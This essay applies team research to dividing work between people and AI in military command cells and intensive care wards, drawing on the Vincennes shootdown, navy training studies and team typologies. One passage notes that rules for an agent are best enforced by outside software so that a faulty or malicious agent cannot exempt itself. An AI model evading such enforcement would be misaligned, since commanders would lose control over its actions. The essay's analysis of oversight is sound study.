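# Using Team Research to Structure the Work of Humans and AI in Command and Control

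## What command and control teams do, and what team research offers them

In *Reimagining Command and Control with Human-Machine Teams*, the retired US Air Force general Clint Hinote (2024) defines command and control as the exercise of authority and direction over assigned people and equipment to carry out a mission, together with the staff and systems that support it. Most of the work is finding out what is happening, working out what could be done, telling the people who must act, and checking whether the action had the effect the commander intended. Armed forces now give parts of this work to artificial intelligence (AI), and hospitals are doing something similar in bedside care. Designers in both fields borrow from team science, the research on how people with different jobs produce a joint result.

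### A command cell and an intensive care team

A small cell might have four people. An intelligence officer reads drone footage, intercepted radio traffic and patrol reports, and judges where the enemy is. A planner drafts possible plans, which armies call courses of action, and works out the timings, fuel and risks of each. The commander picks one and is responsible for the result. An operator flies the drone or passes the order to the artillery, and reports what happened.

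Suppose the cell has to get a supply convoy over a bridge before dawn. The intelligence officer has a report that the bridge is clear, the planner plans a sound route based on it, and the operator has a drone overhead with forty minutes of fuel left. All three can do their jobs well and the convoy can still drive into an ambush, because nobody tells the planner that the report is six hours old, or because the planner never asks for the drone.

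An intensive care team has a similar make-up. A senior doctor decides on treatment, a bedside nurse watches the patient and gives the drugs, a respiratory therapist manages the ventilator, and a pharmacist checks the doses. Decisions are urgent, rank affects who speaks, and a mistake can kill. However, patients do not try to deceive the staff as an adversary might, and a ward treats hundreds of patients a year, while a command post may perform its real task only once.

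*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of the field by an expert committee of the US National Academies, follows the psychologists Salas, Bowers and Cannon-Bowers in defining a team as two or more individuals with common goals, assigned roles and interdependence. Interdependence is the extent to which one member's results depend on what another member does. An infantry soldier relies on a rifle, a helmet and a map, but the committee does not count them as team members because the soldier and the equipment have no shared understanding of the task. It also excludes groups whose members each brief a superior separately and leave with separate orders. By that standard, the four people with the convoy were barely a team that night.

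Taskwork is doing one's own job, such as reading the footage or calculating the fuel. Teamwork is coordinating that job with other members' jobs, such as by mentioning how old the report is or asking for the drone. Because either can fail without the other, the committee holds that adding up the members' performances does not give the team's performance. An AI system that reads footage better than the intelligence officer improves taskwork, but it may leave teamwork unchanged, or make it worse if the officer no longer knows how old the underlying reports are.

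Two further ideas explain how good teams coordinate with so little talk. A shared mental model is a similar understanding among members of the task, the situation and each other's roles, which lets them anticipate one another. For example, an intensive care nurse who hears that a patient's breathing tube will come out at ten has suction and an oxygen mask ready before anyone asks. Transactive memory is a team's knowledge of which member knows what, and its habit of drawing on that member. The psychologist Daniel Wegner introduced the term in the 1980s to describe how couples divide up remembering. On a ward, a doctor who wants to combine two drugs asks the pharmacist instead of memorising every interaction. Both save time, but members can share a mistaken understanding of the situation, or get a wrong answer from the right person.

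### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes was exchanging gunfire with Iranian small boats in the southern Persian Gulf when it fired two missiles at an aircraft that its crew mistook for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The aircraft was Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and all 290 people aboard died.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructs the episode from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection of the aircraft and the decision to fire. Early on, the sailor responsible for identifying aircraft read a military transponder code and announced an F-14. The code probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military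 airfield, because the sailor's equipment was still interrogating that spot almost 90 seconds after the airliner began moving away from it. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew fought the ship, disputed the F-14 label.

In the last minute or so, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who kept track of contacts, called out over the internal circuit that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. The tapes show that it was climbing the whole time. The captain's chief adviser on air defence had the correct altitude on a readout directly in front of him, but he did not look at it and passed on the spoken report. He later told investigators that he had no reason to doubt people he had worked with and found reliable. The captain, Will Rogers, relied on the adviser in the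 same way, and usually did not read the console himself because he thought the operators were better trained to do it.

Each man in that chain reasonably relied on the person the team knew to be the expert, which is what transactive memory is for. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that nobody can double-check every item in the heat of battle. But the experts were working from the shared belief that a fighter was attacking. Navy medical specialists who studied the crew called the result "scenario fulfillment," in which people under stress unconsciously distort incoming data to fit the story they already expect.

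The way the watch was organised made mistakes less likely to be corrected. Rogers had moved air defence coordination to his best officer, who sat beside him, and a less experienced officer had taken over the coordinator's console. U.S. Department of Defense investigators found that this left the coordinator acting largely as a console operator, while the adviser who should have been weighing the evidence was burdened with radio duties. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the arrangement had removed a double check. The petty officer saw the coordinator as weak and had begun to lead. The large screens that the senior officers watched could not show altitude.

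The reviewers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crist thought that the last report "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely to have been decisive, because the first mention of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision, the aircraft had not answered any warnings, and it could have attacked even from its true height of over 13,000 feet. The case is therefore weak evidence that better teamwork would have saved the airliner, but much stronger evidence that a correct reading can appear on a console and never reach the person who decides, even when the system's sensors work as designed.

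### What the navy trained, and what it measured

The investigators recommended a study of stress in ships with complex command systems. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris's *Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer* traces the navy's research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), to the Vincennes and to the frigate Stark, which an Iraqi aircraft had hit with missiles a year earlier. TADMUS ran through the 1990s, and its collected findings were edited by Cannon-Bowers and Salas, two of the three psychologists who wrote the definition of a team given above. According to Green (1994), in *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance*, earlier programmes had tried to give commanders more time by processing and displaying information faster. TADMUS researchers also worked on how the people at the consoles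 made decisions and coordinated.

One early experiment trained teams to maintain a shared mental model through periodic summaries. The tactical action officer, who runs the fight on the captain's behalf, paused at intervals to tell the team how the situation looked, so members then needed to report only what differed from the summary. The theory was that teams under low stress can rely on questions and answers, while teams under high stress do better if members supply what others need without being asked. Six five-person teams took part at the Naval Postgraduate School in California. Two were controls, two received training in coordination, and two received that training plus the summaries. Each team ran a low-stress and a high-stress scenario before and after the training period. Green, who had taken part in the experiment, concluded that the training worked, but there were only two teams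 per condition. The analysis also gave no conclusive sign that the level of stress affected performance, so the experiment could hardly show that the training protects a team against stress.

Johnston, Paris and Smith set out the plan for the larger, final experiment in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (1999). All the training that the programme had developed would have taken about twelve and a half hours, so they cut it to five and a half. Officers spent two and a half hours on a computer course in decision making and half an hour learning to recognise good and bad teamwork. They spent the other two and a half hours on practice scenarios, after which the team criticised its own performance using a structured guide. The shortened training left out the stress management lessons, even though the programme was about decision making under stress. The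 captain and the tactical action officer also got a decision aid, a display that ranked the most pressing contacts and sorted each one's history by whether it suggested a friendly, neutral or hostile craft.

Johnston, Fiore and colleagues (2002), in *Application of Cognitive Load Theory to Developing a Measure of Team Decision* *Efficiency*, report what happened. Ninety-six navy officers, with nearly ten years' service on average, formed sixteen six-person teams. Eight teams had the training and the decision aid, and eight had neither. Every team then fought four 30-minute air defence scenarios on networked computers. The researchers took three measures:

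- A rater who did not know which teams had the training scored teamwork on eleven items, from transcripts and video.
- Two more raters checked whether the team detected, identified and responded to the critical aircraft correctly and on time, against standards set by experts.
- The officers rated their own workload after each scenario.

The trained teams scored clearly higher on information exchange, communication quality and leadership. They did not differ from the untrained teams on backing each other up by enough to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. These results are fair evidence that a few hours of instruction can improve teamwork among people who already know their own jobs.

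The effect on results is harder to read. Johnston and colleagues combined performance and workload in one efficiency score,

E = (z_performance − z_workload) / √2,

where each z is a distance from the average, in standard deviations. A positive score means that performance was high relative to the effort that people reported. The means were as follows.

| Part of the team or task | Training and decision aid | Neither |
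|---|---|---|
| Captain and tactical action officer | +0.199 | −0.315 |
| The other four members | −0.049 | +0.081 |
| Detecting and identifying aircraft | +0.035 | −0.076 |
| Planning and carrying out the response | +0.115 | −0.158 |
| Correct actions, on time | +0.012 | −0.054 |
| Correct actions, but late | +0.138 | −0.180 |

All six members of a team share one performance score, so any gap between the first two rows within a column can come only from workload. Solving the formula for workload shows that the two senior officers in the untrained teams rated their workload more than half a standard deviation higher than their juniors did. In the teams with training and the aid, the senior officers rated theirs about a third of a standard deviation lower than their juniors did. Much of the benefit was therefore a lower workload for the two senior officers, who had the new display.

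The result in the last row is awkward for an air defence team because the advantage appeared mainly in actions that were correct but late. The researchers interpret this as more deliberate work without extra effort. Even this advantage rests on a one-tailed follow-up test, run after the broader comparison of timing failed to reach significance.

The researchers also could not assign officers to conditions at random, and because the training and the decision aid were introduced together, it is impossible to tell which produced the results. Five teams had used the aid without the training in 1998, but the later analysis compares only the two main groups. An organisation that buys an AI system and a training course together, and then measures only once, will likewise be unable to tell their effects apart.

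### AI in the command post and on the ward

In 2026, software does some of the work that the intelligence officer and the planner in the convoy example did by hand. CBS News (2026) visited an operations centre in Agadir, Morocco, during the multinational exercise African Lion. Staff there used Maven, a Pentagon system built by Palantir that searches large amounts of battlefield data for patterns and ranks what commanders should see, including possible targets. Military and industry sources told the reporters that people query it in plain English through Claude, Anthropic's language model. An American lieutenant colonel said one decision took three minutes, when five years earlier it might have taken two or three hours. A person still approved the target and ordered the strike. The figure is one officer's estimate for one drill, and it covers only speed. Fast data does not guarantee a sound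 decision, since the crew of the Vincennes also had fast and accurate data when they shot down an airliner.

Planning is changing in the same direction. The US Air Force has tried out AI-drafted courses of action at Nellis, in Nevada. Hinote expected machines to take over reading and writing task orders and assessing progress on the battlefield, reasoning that machines do not tire. In hospitals, some ventilators adjust their own settings to the patient's measured breathing and blood oxygen. Many of these follow fixed control rules rather than rules learned from data, but the nurse still has to notice when the machine acts wrongly, much as someone working with AI does.

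The US Air Force Research Laboratory had this kind of change in mind when it asked the National Academies to examine the research. The eleven-member committee included specialists in human factors, organisational psychology, AI and military operations, and had nine months from May 2021. It started from about forty years of work on automation, most of it discouraging about how well people oversee automated systems. According to the committee's summary of that work, people often misunderstand what an automated system will do next. Their attention drifts while it runs well, and they are then slow to notice and understand a fault. When its recommendation is wrong, they are more likely to make the same error themselves, and the manual skills they would need to take over fade with disuse.

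A better algorithm makes these problems less common but does not remove them, because they arise between the person and the machine. The committee thought team research could help with them. Its members argued that the need for coordination grows as a technology becomes more capable, and that people working with AI will need the habits of good teams, such as adapting to new demands and backing each other up. They defended the language of teams for these reasons, though critics object to calling software a teammate. They denied that the language implies equal authority or responsibility.

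The National Academies committee did not expect the benefits to come by themselves. People commonly assume that a human-AI team, meaning one or more people and one or more AI systems that depend on each other to reach a shared goal, will outperform either working alone. In the committee's judgement it will not, unless the people can do four things:

1. understand and predict the behaviour of the AI system;
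2. develop an appropriate level of trust in it;
3. make accurate decisions based on its input;
4. exert control over it in a timely and appropriate manner.

When a ventilator reduces its support overnight, the nurse has to know why and what it will do next. The nurse has to watch it closely with the kind of patient on whom it tends to err, but not constantly with other patients. The nurse must also interpret its alarm correctly and be able to override the machine before the patient tires. The patient can die if the unit fails at any one of these tasks.

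The four conditions are expert judgement, drawn mostly from research on older kinds of automation. Some of what the committee wrote about AI is also out of date. It listed natural language among the weak points of many algorithms, but four years later staff officers were questioning a database in plain English. The conditions have held up better, because each describes something people must be able to do, and a more capable system may well be harder to predict. The committee could not weight the conditions, because it knew of no model that quantified the relative importance of the factors that make a human-AI team work. A commander or ward manager who can fix only one of the four therefore gets no help in choosing which.

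## Choosing the relationship: tool, subordinate or teammate

Before a unit divides up work, it has to decide what kind of relationship its people will have with the AI system. A tool does what its user asks, and the user does all the coordinating. A subordinate receives a goal and some limits, and works out the steps. A teammate also depends on its teammates' work, and they expect it to help them, for instance by pointing out changes.

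Suppose an AI system drafts a convoy's route using a six-hour-old report that a bridge is clear. If the system is a tool, the planner has to check the age of the report. If it is a teammate, the planner may reasonably expect it to warn that the report is old, so the designers have to build that warning. It is dangerous for a planner to expect the warning from a system designed only as a tool, because the report's age may then go unchecked.

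### The dispute over the word "teammate"

The National Academies committee also argued that team membership depends on what a member does, and saw no reason why every member should be human. Armed forces have long worked with animals, and after an apartment block collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, rescuers searched the rubble with drones and with dogs, which nobody expected to search as a person would. The committee conceded that the AI systems of the time fell well short of being good teammates, but thought it useful to specify the criteria they failed to meet. Johnson and Vera (2019) had similarly argued that one of the most prominent gaps in intelligent systems was a lack of "teaming intelligence", roughly the skill of managing interdependence.

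The committee quotes objections from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who doubts that designers can build a system that acts as a teammate and expects the term to mislead and disappoint users. He prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make clear that the system serves a person who stays in control.

There is good evidence that people expect too much of machines. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) describes a simulator study by Sarter and Woods of 18 experienced airline pilots. Each pilot entered altitude limits for the approach to a runway. Air traffic control then switched the flight to the parallel runway, and the pilot entered the change. A human co-pilot would have known that the limits still applied, but the flight computer deleted them, and the only sign was that two indications vanished from the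 display. Four pilots never noticed or understood what had happened. Of the 14 who did, 12 were too late to keep the aircraft within the limits.

Shneiderman's side can cite this result, but it does not show that the "teammate" label caused the problem. Klein and colleagues do not suggest that anyone had presented the flight computer to the pilots as a teammate. The pilots assumed that it would remember what they had told it, as most people would. Calling it a supertool would probably not have helped the other sixteen, but keeping the limits or announcing their deletion might have.

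The National Academies committee also proposed a measure, the over-promise rate, that supports its critics' argument. The rate is the share of situations involving an AI system in which the system falls short of what people expected. If a drafting system disappoints the planner on 30 requests out of 200, its rate is 15 per cent. The rate falls if the system improves or if people expect less of it. A word that raises expectations without improving the system therefore increases the rate, and the committee's insistence that "team" does not imply equal authority does not solve this problem.

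Groom and Nass made a more basic objection in 2007. They argued that teaming is a human activity, and that animals and machines can assist a team without belonging to it. Carter-Browne, Paletz and colleagues (2021), in *There is No "AI" in Teams*, call this circular, because it defines teammates as human and then concludes that machines cannot be teammates. They also answer three narrower complaints:

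- People will look for human qualities in an AI teammate and reject it when they find none. Carter-Browne and colleagues reply that a system can present itself as a machine and be frank about its limits.
- Machines cannot take part in trust, because losing it does not affect them. The reply is that a system can track how reliable each colleague is, and is vulnerable in the sense that it may depend on a colleague's input to do its job.
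- AI is too inflexible. The reply is that a teammate needs flexibility only within its own task.

The reply on trust is the weakest. A system that receives a false report produces a bad plan, but the people in the convoy bear the consequences. This difference matters most for legal and moral responsibility, which calling the system a tool, subordinate or teammate does not settle. The complaint about inflexibility is much weaker than it was in 2021, because a single language model can now search a battlefield database and draft a plan.

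Klein and colleagues have a subtler objection, based on their view that joint work depends on a "Basic Compact", a usually unspoken agreement to do what coordination requires. In their example, Bob does not know the way home from a party, so he follows Alice's car. Alice therefore has to slow down, avoid clever shortcuts, and tell Bob if she decides to go somewhere else. Klein and colleagues wrote that no automation existing or on the horizon could enter fully into such an agreement. At best, a machine might one day join a team as a young child can, taking words literally and missing what matters to the others. They also saw a trade-off that better engineering may not remove, because a machine that adapts more to its colleagues becomes harder for them to predict.

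The forecast is more than twenty years old, and today's language models handle nuance far better than anything its authors had seen. The point about predictability has held up better. These critics did not want designers to give up. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues set out what a machine would have to do to be a team player. Their position is close to that of the National Academies committee, although the two groups differ on how near machines are to meeting the conditions.

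Carter-Browne and colleagues offer the most usable test for classifying a particular system. A smart speaker that answers commands is a shared resource. An AI system that communicates with only one person is that person's assistant, even if the person belongs to a team. To be a team member, a system must have its own view of the team's goals and be able to share it. In their rescue example, the crew orders the AI in a ground vehicle to search one location, and the AI tells them that survivors are more likely to be at another. By this test, a drafting system that only the planner can query is the planner's assistant, even if its vendor calls it a teammate.

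Bruni et al., who build such systems, found the debate "quite sterile" and proposed "sidekick" instead, a term Shneiderman had already listed among the images that might mislead people.

### AI under command

Some military writers would rather treat AI as a subordinate than as a tool. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026), a cyber officer in the US Air Force, objects to a Pentagon poster that urges staff to "use" AI, because people use tools but command forces. He is writing about agents, which are AI models with tools, memory and a planning loop that let them pursue a task by themselves. He wants officers to direct them by mission command, in which a commander sets the purpose and limits and leaves the method to subordinates, who must be able to carry on when communications fail.

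Nichols sees two differences between agents and human subordinates. The service can retrain, relieve or punish a person who fails, but an agent has no career to end, so the commander alone answers for an agent's failure. Agents can also fail together, because a thousand of them may run on the same model and share the same flaw.

Commanders also need to know what each subordinate can do, and AI performance is uneven. Nichols cites tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task on all six attempts but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A person who succeeded at the harder task could probably do the easier one, but a commander cannot assume this of an AI agent and has to qualify it task by task.

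He proposes that about half a dozen officers each run a unit of agents for a year, on real missions, with ten people:

- a commander, a deputy and a mission commander;
- a technical officer who certifies the models;
- a lawyer who sets authorities and boundaries before each mission;
- five non-commissioned officers who turn the commander's intent into standards and carry out the mission.

The units would start with intelligence and cyber operations and would not use lethal force. They would record every model version, mission order, task given to an agent and human intervention. Nichols's evidence comes from a hobby project, a set of agents in his basement that search for underpriced computer hardware, and he admits that only he audits it. His essay is therefore a fairly sensible proposal for gathering evidence.

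*Synthesized Command & Control*, an article from the US National Defense University, proposes building the commander's intent and the operational limits into the AI system, where they apply continuously, instead of relying on a person to step in now and then. Klein and colleagues described something similar in 2004, which they called policies, but they added the condition that software outside the agent enforces them, so that a faulty or malicious agent cannot exempt itself. This condition is worth keeping. Outside software can enforce a rule such as "never route a convoy through this village", but it cannot enforce intent, because the agent has to interpret it.

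Putting a commander in charge does not remove the need for teamwork. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* quotes the US Army's manual, which requires competent subordinates who work in "an environment of mutual trust and shared understanding". A commander who gives an agent a purpose and then loses contact with it depends on that understanding more than a planner who checks each draft does. Treating an agent as a subordinate therefore requires much of what treating it as a teammate requires, and the commander must also accept all of the blame.

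### Describing the unit by six characteristics

Since all three labels leave so much open, it is safer to describe how the unit will work before choosing a label. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) provides a checklist for this. It first covers how many people and AI systems there are, what the team is for, what each member does, and how people and AI interact. It then covers six characteristics from Wildman and colleagues' 2012 synthesis of research on human teams.

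1. Task interdependence. In pooled work, members contribute without interacting, as when four analysts count vehicles in separate batches of footage and somebody adds up the totals. In sequential work, one member has to act before the next can. Reciprocal work goes back and forth between two members at a time. Intensive work involves all the members at once.
2. Role structure. Roles are functional if members differ so much in expertise that they could not swap, and divisional if each does one part of a job that any of them could do.
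3. Leadership structure. The leader may be a manager outside the team, one designated member, or a temporary leader who hands over to another. In distributed leadership, several members lead at the same time.
4. Communication structure. Messages may pass through a central member (hub-and-wheel), go up and down a hierarchy (chain), or travel freely between all members (star).
5. Physical distribution. Members may be colocated, distributed, or a mixture. For an AI system, Hughes and Habli ask whether it is in the same room or environment as the people.
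6. Life span. An ad hoc team forms for one event and disbands, while a long-term team continues, even if its membership changes.

Hughes and Habli used this scheme to find out what researchers mean by a human-AI team. They searched three databases for papers published before April 2025 and got 552 results. Removing duplicates, books and similar items left 366, of which 288 used the phrase "human-AI team" in the title or keywords. They excluded 27 that were about something else and nine that either used the phrase only as a keyword or were inaccessible, which left 252. They then excluded 111 papers that used the phrase only to refer to the performance of some system that included people and AI, with no further information about the set-up. Of the remaining 141, 22 were about building AI systems. Of the 119 left, 57 reported experiments, but four of those experiments involved no AI. The final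 sample was 53 papers reporting 54 studies.

Five types account for 42 of the studies.

| Type | Members | Interdependence | Roles | Leadership | Communication | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | One person, one AI | Sequential | Functional | Designated | Chain | 18 |
| Ad hoc dependency | Three or more | Intensive | Functional | Distributed | Star | 11 |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | One person, one AI | Reciprocal | Functional | Designated | Chain | 6 |
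| Paired equanimity | One person, one AI | Reciprocal | Divisional | Distributed | Star | 4 |
| Group equanimity | Three or more | Intensive | Divisional | Distributed | Star | 3 |

In a typical AI assistant study, the system suggests what a photograph shows and a person, who could do the whole job alone, makes the final decision. In ad hoc forced dependency, the person cannot do the job alone, because the AI has information or abilities that the person lacks or because one player cannot perform every step. In one such experiment, a person and an AI-controlled drone searched for hostages. Such a team might also consist of a human pilot, a human photographer and an AI navigator on a reconnaissance flight. The researchers use "equanimity" to describe teams whose members do the same job, such as a person and an AI chasing the ball together in the video game *Rocket League*, or a group that answers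 quiz questions with an AI.

The types are preliminary. One researcher did the coding, and the search missed work that uses other terms, such as "human-autonomy teaming". Physical distribution and life span were hard to apply to software, so Hughes and Habli left them out when they sorted the studies into types. They also doubt that every study in the sample describes a team. If an AI teammate must be more than a tool and bring its own abilities, 25 of the 54 studies do not qualify. Carter-Browne and colleagues require a team to have at least two people and one AI, which would exclude the 34 studies that pair one person with one AI.

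No study examined teams with pooled work or a manager outside the team. The lack of research on outside managers is a problem for armed forces, where a higher headquarters often directs a cell from another location. A unit that matches none of the studied types will also find it harder to judge whether published findings apply to it.

### A planning cell and an intensive care team

Suppose the four-person cell from the convoy example gets an AI system that drafts courses of action. The planner asks for options, corrects them, and takes the best two to the commander. On the ward, the senior doctor, nurse, respiratory therapist and pharmacist work with a ventilator that adjusts its own settings. Bienefeld and colleagues simulated such a team, in which four people worked with an AI that ventilated the patient and suggested diagnoses. The ward column below starts from Hughes and Habli's coding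 of that simulation, and the cell column applies the same definitions.

| Characteristic | Planning cell | Intensive care team |
|---|---|---|
| Task interdependence | Sequential | Intensive |
| Role structure | Functional, but the planner can also draft | Functional |
| Leadership | Designated: the commander | Distributed |
| Communication | Chain: AI to planner to commander | Star |
| Physical distribution | Mixed: the AI may run on a distant server | Colocated |
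| Life span | Ad hoc for one operation, long term for a standing staff | Ad hoc in an emergency, long term as a ward |

The first row makes the most difference. The drafting system stops once it hands over the options, and nothing happens until a person picks one. Designers can put the safeguards at that point, for example by printing the age of the oldest intelligence report next to each option. The ventilator acts without waiting for a person. If the nurse gives a sedative and the patient breathes less, the ventilator gives more support, and a doctor who looks in a minute later sees a stable patient. Klein and colleagues describe the same problem in aircraft, where an autopilot can silently compensate for ice on a wing until it reaches its limit and the crew has to take over, late and unprepared. An alarm set at a fixed threshold tends to sound either too early or too late, so the ventilator's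 display should continuously show how hard the machine is working and how close it is to its limits.

The way roles are divided between people and the system determines the fallback if the system fails. The planner can draft a route by hand, so the cell can manage without the system as long as the planner still practices now and then. A commentary in The Cipher Brief warns that planning at the click of a button could weaken officers' critical analysis. No nurse can adjust a ventilator breath by breath all night, so the ward's fallback has to be a simpler mode on the machine, which someone on every shift has to know how to set.

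Leadership and communication affect who needs to see the system's output and who needs to be able to stop the system. In the cell, one screen for the planner may be enough, but then every caveat reaches the commander through one person, much as the false altitude reached the captain of the Vincennes. Giving the intelligence officer access as well would add a check, but several people would then rely on the planner's assistant, and each would need to know what it had shown the others. At the bedside, several people act on what the ventilator is doing, so they all need to be able to read it, and whoever is nearest may have to override it.

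The cell also has to plan for losing its connection, which is one reason Nichols wants models that units can run themselves. For the ventilator, the harder problem is the change of shift, because the incoming nurse needs to know what the machine did overnight.

A single description of the team may not be enough, as the last row shows. For most of the night, the ward's work is a reciprocal exchange between one nurse and one machine, but it becomes intensive when the patient deteriorates. Hughes and Habli say the characteristics they list describe a team at a particular moment, so a designer should fill in the list at least twice, once for a routine hour and once for the worst hour.

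For now, the cell can reasonably treat its drafting system as a tool. A commentary in Small Wars Journal notes that many products sold as AI only retrieve or summarise information, while newer agents read live data and generate courses of action as the situation changes. If the supplier installs such an update and the system starts revising the route while the convoy is moving, the work is no longer sequential and the planner no longer has a checkpoint. The cell then has to go through the list again before using the new version.

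The ventilator is harder to classify. By the test of Carter-Browne and colleagues, a ventilator that only follows its control rules is not a team member, because it has no view of the team's goals and cannot object to an order. Yet the staff depend on it from minute to minute, as they depend on each other. Because it cannot explain itself as a colleague would, the ward has to compensate, for example by making the respiratory therapist responsible for telling the others what the machine is doing and why.

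## Dividing the work between people and AI

Once a unit has described its team, it has to decide who does what. The oldest method is to list what people and machines each do better, then give each task to the better side. A group led by the American psychologist Paul Fitts wrote such a list in 1951, when writing about air traffic control. They judged that people were better than the machines of the day at noticing faint signals, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding fast and with precise force, repeating routine operations, holding information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once.

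Some entries are out of date, since software now finds tumours that radiologists overlook. But a corrected list would still treat the tasks as separate. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) quotes the organisation theorists March, Simon and Guetzkow on assigning tasks: "if taken literally, problems of coordination are eliminated". In the convoy example, the list would have the machine retrieve reports and the intelligence officer judge them. The machine finds the report on the bridge in a second, but the officer's judgement depends on the report's age, which the machine may not pass on. If it doesn't, the convoy is no safer, even though each task went to the better performer.

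Engineers later tried to make the division flexible, so that a system could take over tasks during the work, for instance when its operator was overloaded. Johnson and several of his co-authors, who had built such systems for years, found it hard to identify what to shift and when. It was harder still to foresee how a shift would affect everyone else's work, since a machine that takes over one person's task usually changes the tasks around it.

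### Interdependence analysis

Johnson and colleagues start from the links between tasks. A link is hard if one party cannot do the job without the other, and soft if help is optional but makes the result better or quicker, as when someone mentions that it has started to rain. They suspect that great teams differ from good ones in how well they handle the soft links. Their method, interdependence analysis, has six steps.

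1. Break the job into tasks, and write down the knowledge, skills, information and resources that each one requires.
2. List the ways the team could do each task. Each alternative has one performer and one or more supporters, and the designer then swaps them round.
3. Rate every possible performer. Green means able to do the task alone, yellow means able but not fully reliable, orange means having only part of what the task needs, and red means unable.
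4. Rate every possible supporter. Here red means unable to help, orange means that the performer cannot manage without the help, yellow means that it makes the result more reliable, and green means that it makes the work more efficient.
5. Decide which of these relationships to support, and work out what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct in the other.
6. Build the system, then check whether the new arrangement has upset any other row.

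Their example is a robot, built by the roboticist Terrence Fong in 2001, that could steer around obstacles but could not always tell whether it could drive through one. The robot therefore rates yellow as performer, and a person who can look at the obstacle rates yellow as supporter. For the person to help, they have to see the obstacle (observe), the robot has to ask before it goes on (predict), and the answer has to change what the robot does (direct). Fong met all three requirements with a picture and a yes-or-no question on a handheld computer.

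The last step matters because every arrangement creates new needs. For example, a guide dog makes up for its owner's lack of sight, but the owner then needs a way to tell the dog where to go.

The table below applies the method to the planning cell and its drafting system. The ratings are assumptions about a plausible system, and a real cell would have to get its ratings from tests.

| Task | Can do it alone | Can support | Observe | Predict | Direct |
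|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the purpose and limits | Commander | AI, by pointing out gaps | Planner sees how the system has interpreted the order | System asks about unclear limits before it drafts | Commander can correct the interpretation |
| Select the intelligence | AI, but it may use stale reports | Intelligence officer | Officer sees the source and age of each report | System flags every report over an agreed age | Officer can exclude a report or send the drone |
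| Draft routes | AI; planner, more slowly | Each other | Planner sees the assumptions behind each route | Routes change only when the planner reruns them | Planner can rule out a road |
| Work out timings and fuel | AI, if its inputs are current | Operator | System receives the drone's actual fuel level | Operator updates it at fixed intervals | Planner can add a safety margin |
| Look for ways the plan could fail | Nobody reliably | AI and intelligence officer | Each receives the other's objections | System tests every option, including its favourite | Officer can add an enemy move and rerun |
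| Choose | Commander | AI and planner, by comparing options | Commander sees the rejected options and why they failed | Options stay fixed while the commander decides | Commander can send them all back |

The second row is the one that would have helped the convoy, because it lets the officer catch a stale report. Somebody has to act on the age flag while the drone still has fuel, so the cell must also decide who that is. In the fourth row, the machine instead depends on the operator for a current fuel figure. The last row records a rule as well as an ability, because the system could pick an option but the cell does not let it.

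A designer can fill in every cell of such a table without putting everything on the screen. Johnson and colleagues warn that too much information can be as big a problem as too little, and they ask only for enough to support the relationships the designer has chosen.

### The robot contest

The method's main trial was a 2013 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Twenty-six teams remotely operated the same simulated humanoid robot, which had to cross rough ground, drive a car, and connect a hose to a tap and turn the tap on. DARPA delayed every signal by at least half a second and limited bandwidth to encourage teams to make the robot autonomous. Johnson's team, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, accepted the bandwidth penalty and designed for a robot and an operator working together. The team came first with 52 of 60 points, and the runners-up scored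 39.

The team tried to automate part of the hose task by recording a successful grasp and having the robot replay it as a script, with no part for the operator. The script kept failing because, as the table showed, only the operator could verify the grasp. The team then let the operator watch the script step by step, but an operator who saw a mistake coming could only abort. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step. Over the five hose runs, the team used 50 scripts, and only half of them ran without intervention. Eight failed, and the team recovered from all eight.

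This is at best suggestive evidence for the method. The people who invented it were also the contestants, and no second team used the same software without the analysis. They had also put much effort into their walking software, which may explain much of the lead. Johnson and colleagues concede that a creative designer could have thought of the same interface without a table. The script is better evidence because the robot and the task stayed the same while the operator's part changed, but Johnson and colleagues give no failure counts for the earlier versions.

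### Reasoning, memory and attention

Interdependence analysis starts with single tasks. In *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) start instead with three things that any group has to do together. They aim for synergy, which they call complementarity, where people and AI together do better than either would alone.

Reasoning covers how the team interprets information, weighs options and justifies a decision. Gonzalez and colleagues would have the AI act as a critic that points out hidden assumptions and conflicts between goals, while people settle questions of value and answer for the result. Memory covers what the team knows and where it stores that knowledge. The AI would retrieve past decisions and show who knows what, and people would check that the material is correct and current. Attention covers what the team watches and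 in what order. The AI would scan everything continuously, and people would handle the ambiguous or novel cases. A fourth element, which Gonzalez and colleagues call meta-coordination, coordinates the other three through rules on who decides what and when to escalate a problem to someone senior.

The framework quickly sorts the planning cell's tasks in the earlier table. Selecting intelligence is mostly memory, flagging old reports is attention, and looking for ways the plan could fail is reasoning. The framework helps check for omissions, because a cell that has bought a drafting system may have thought only about reasoning. However, much of it is a newer version of the 1951 list, with the strengths and weaknesses of machines in one column and those of people in the next, and it will become outdated in the same way. It improves on that list by adding a column on how to combine the two.

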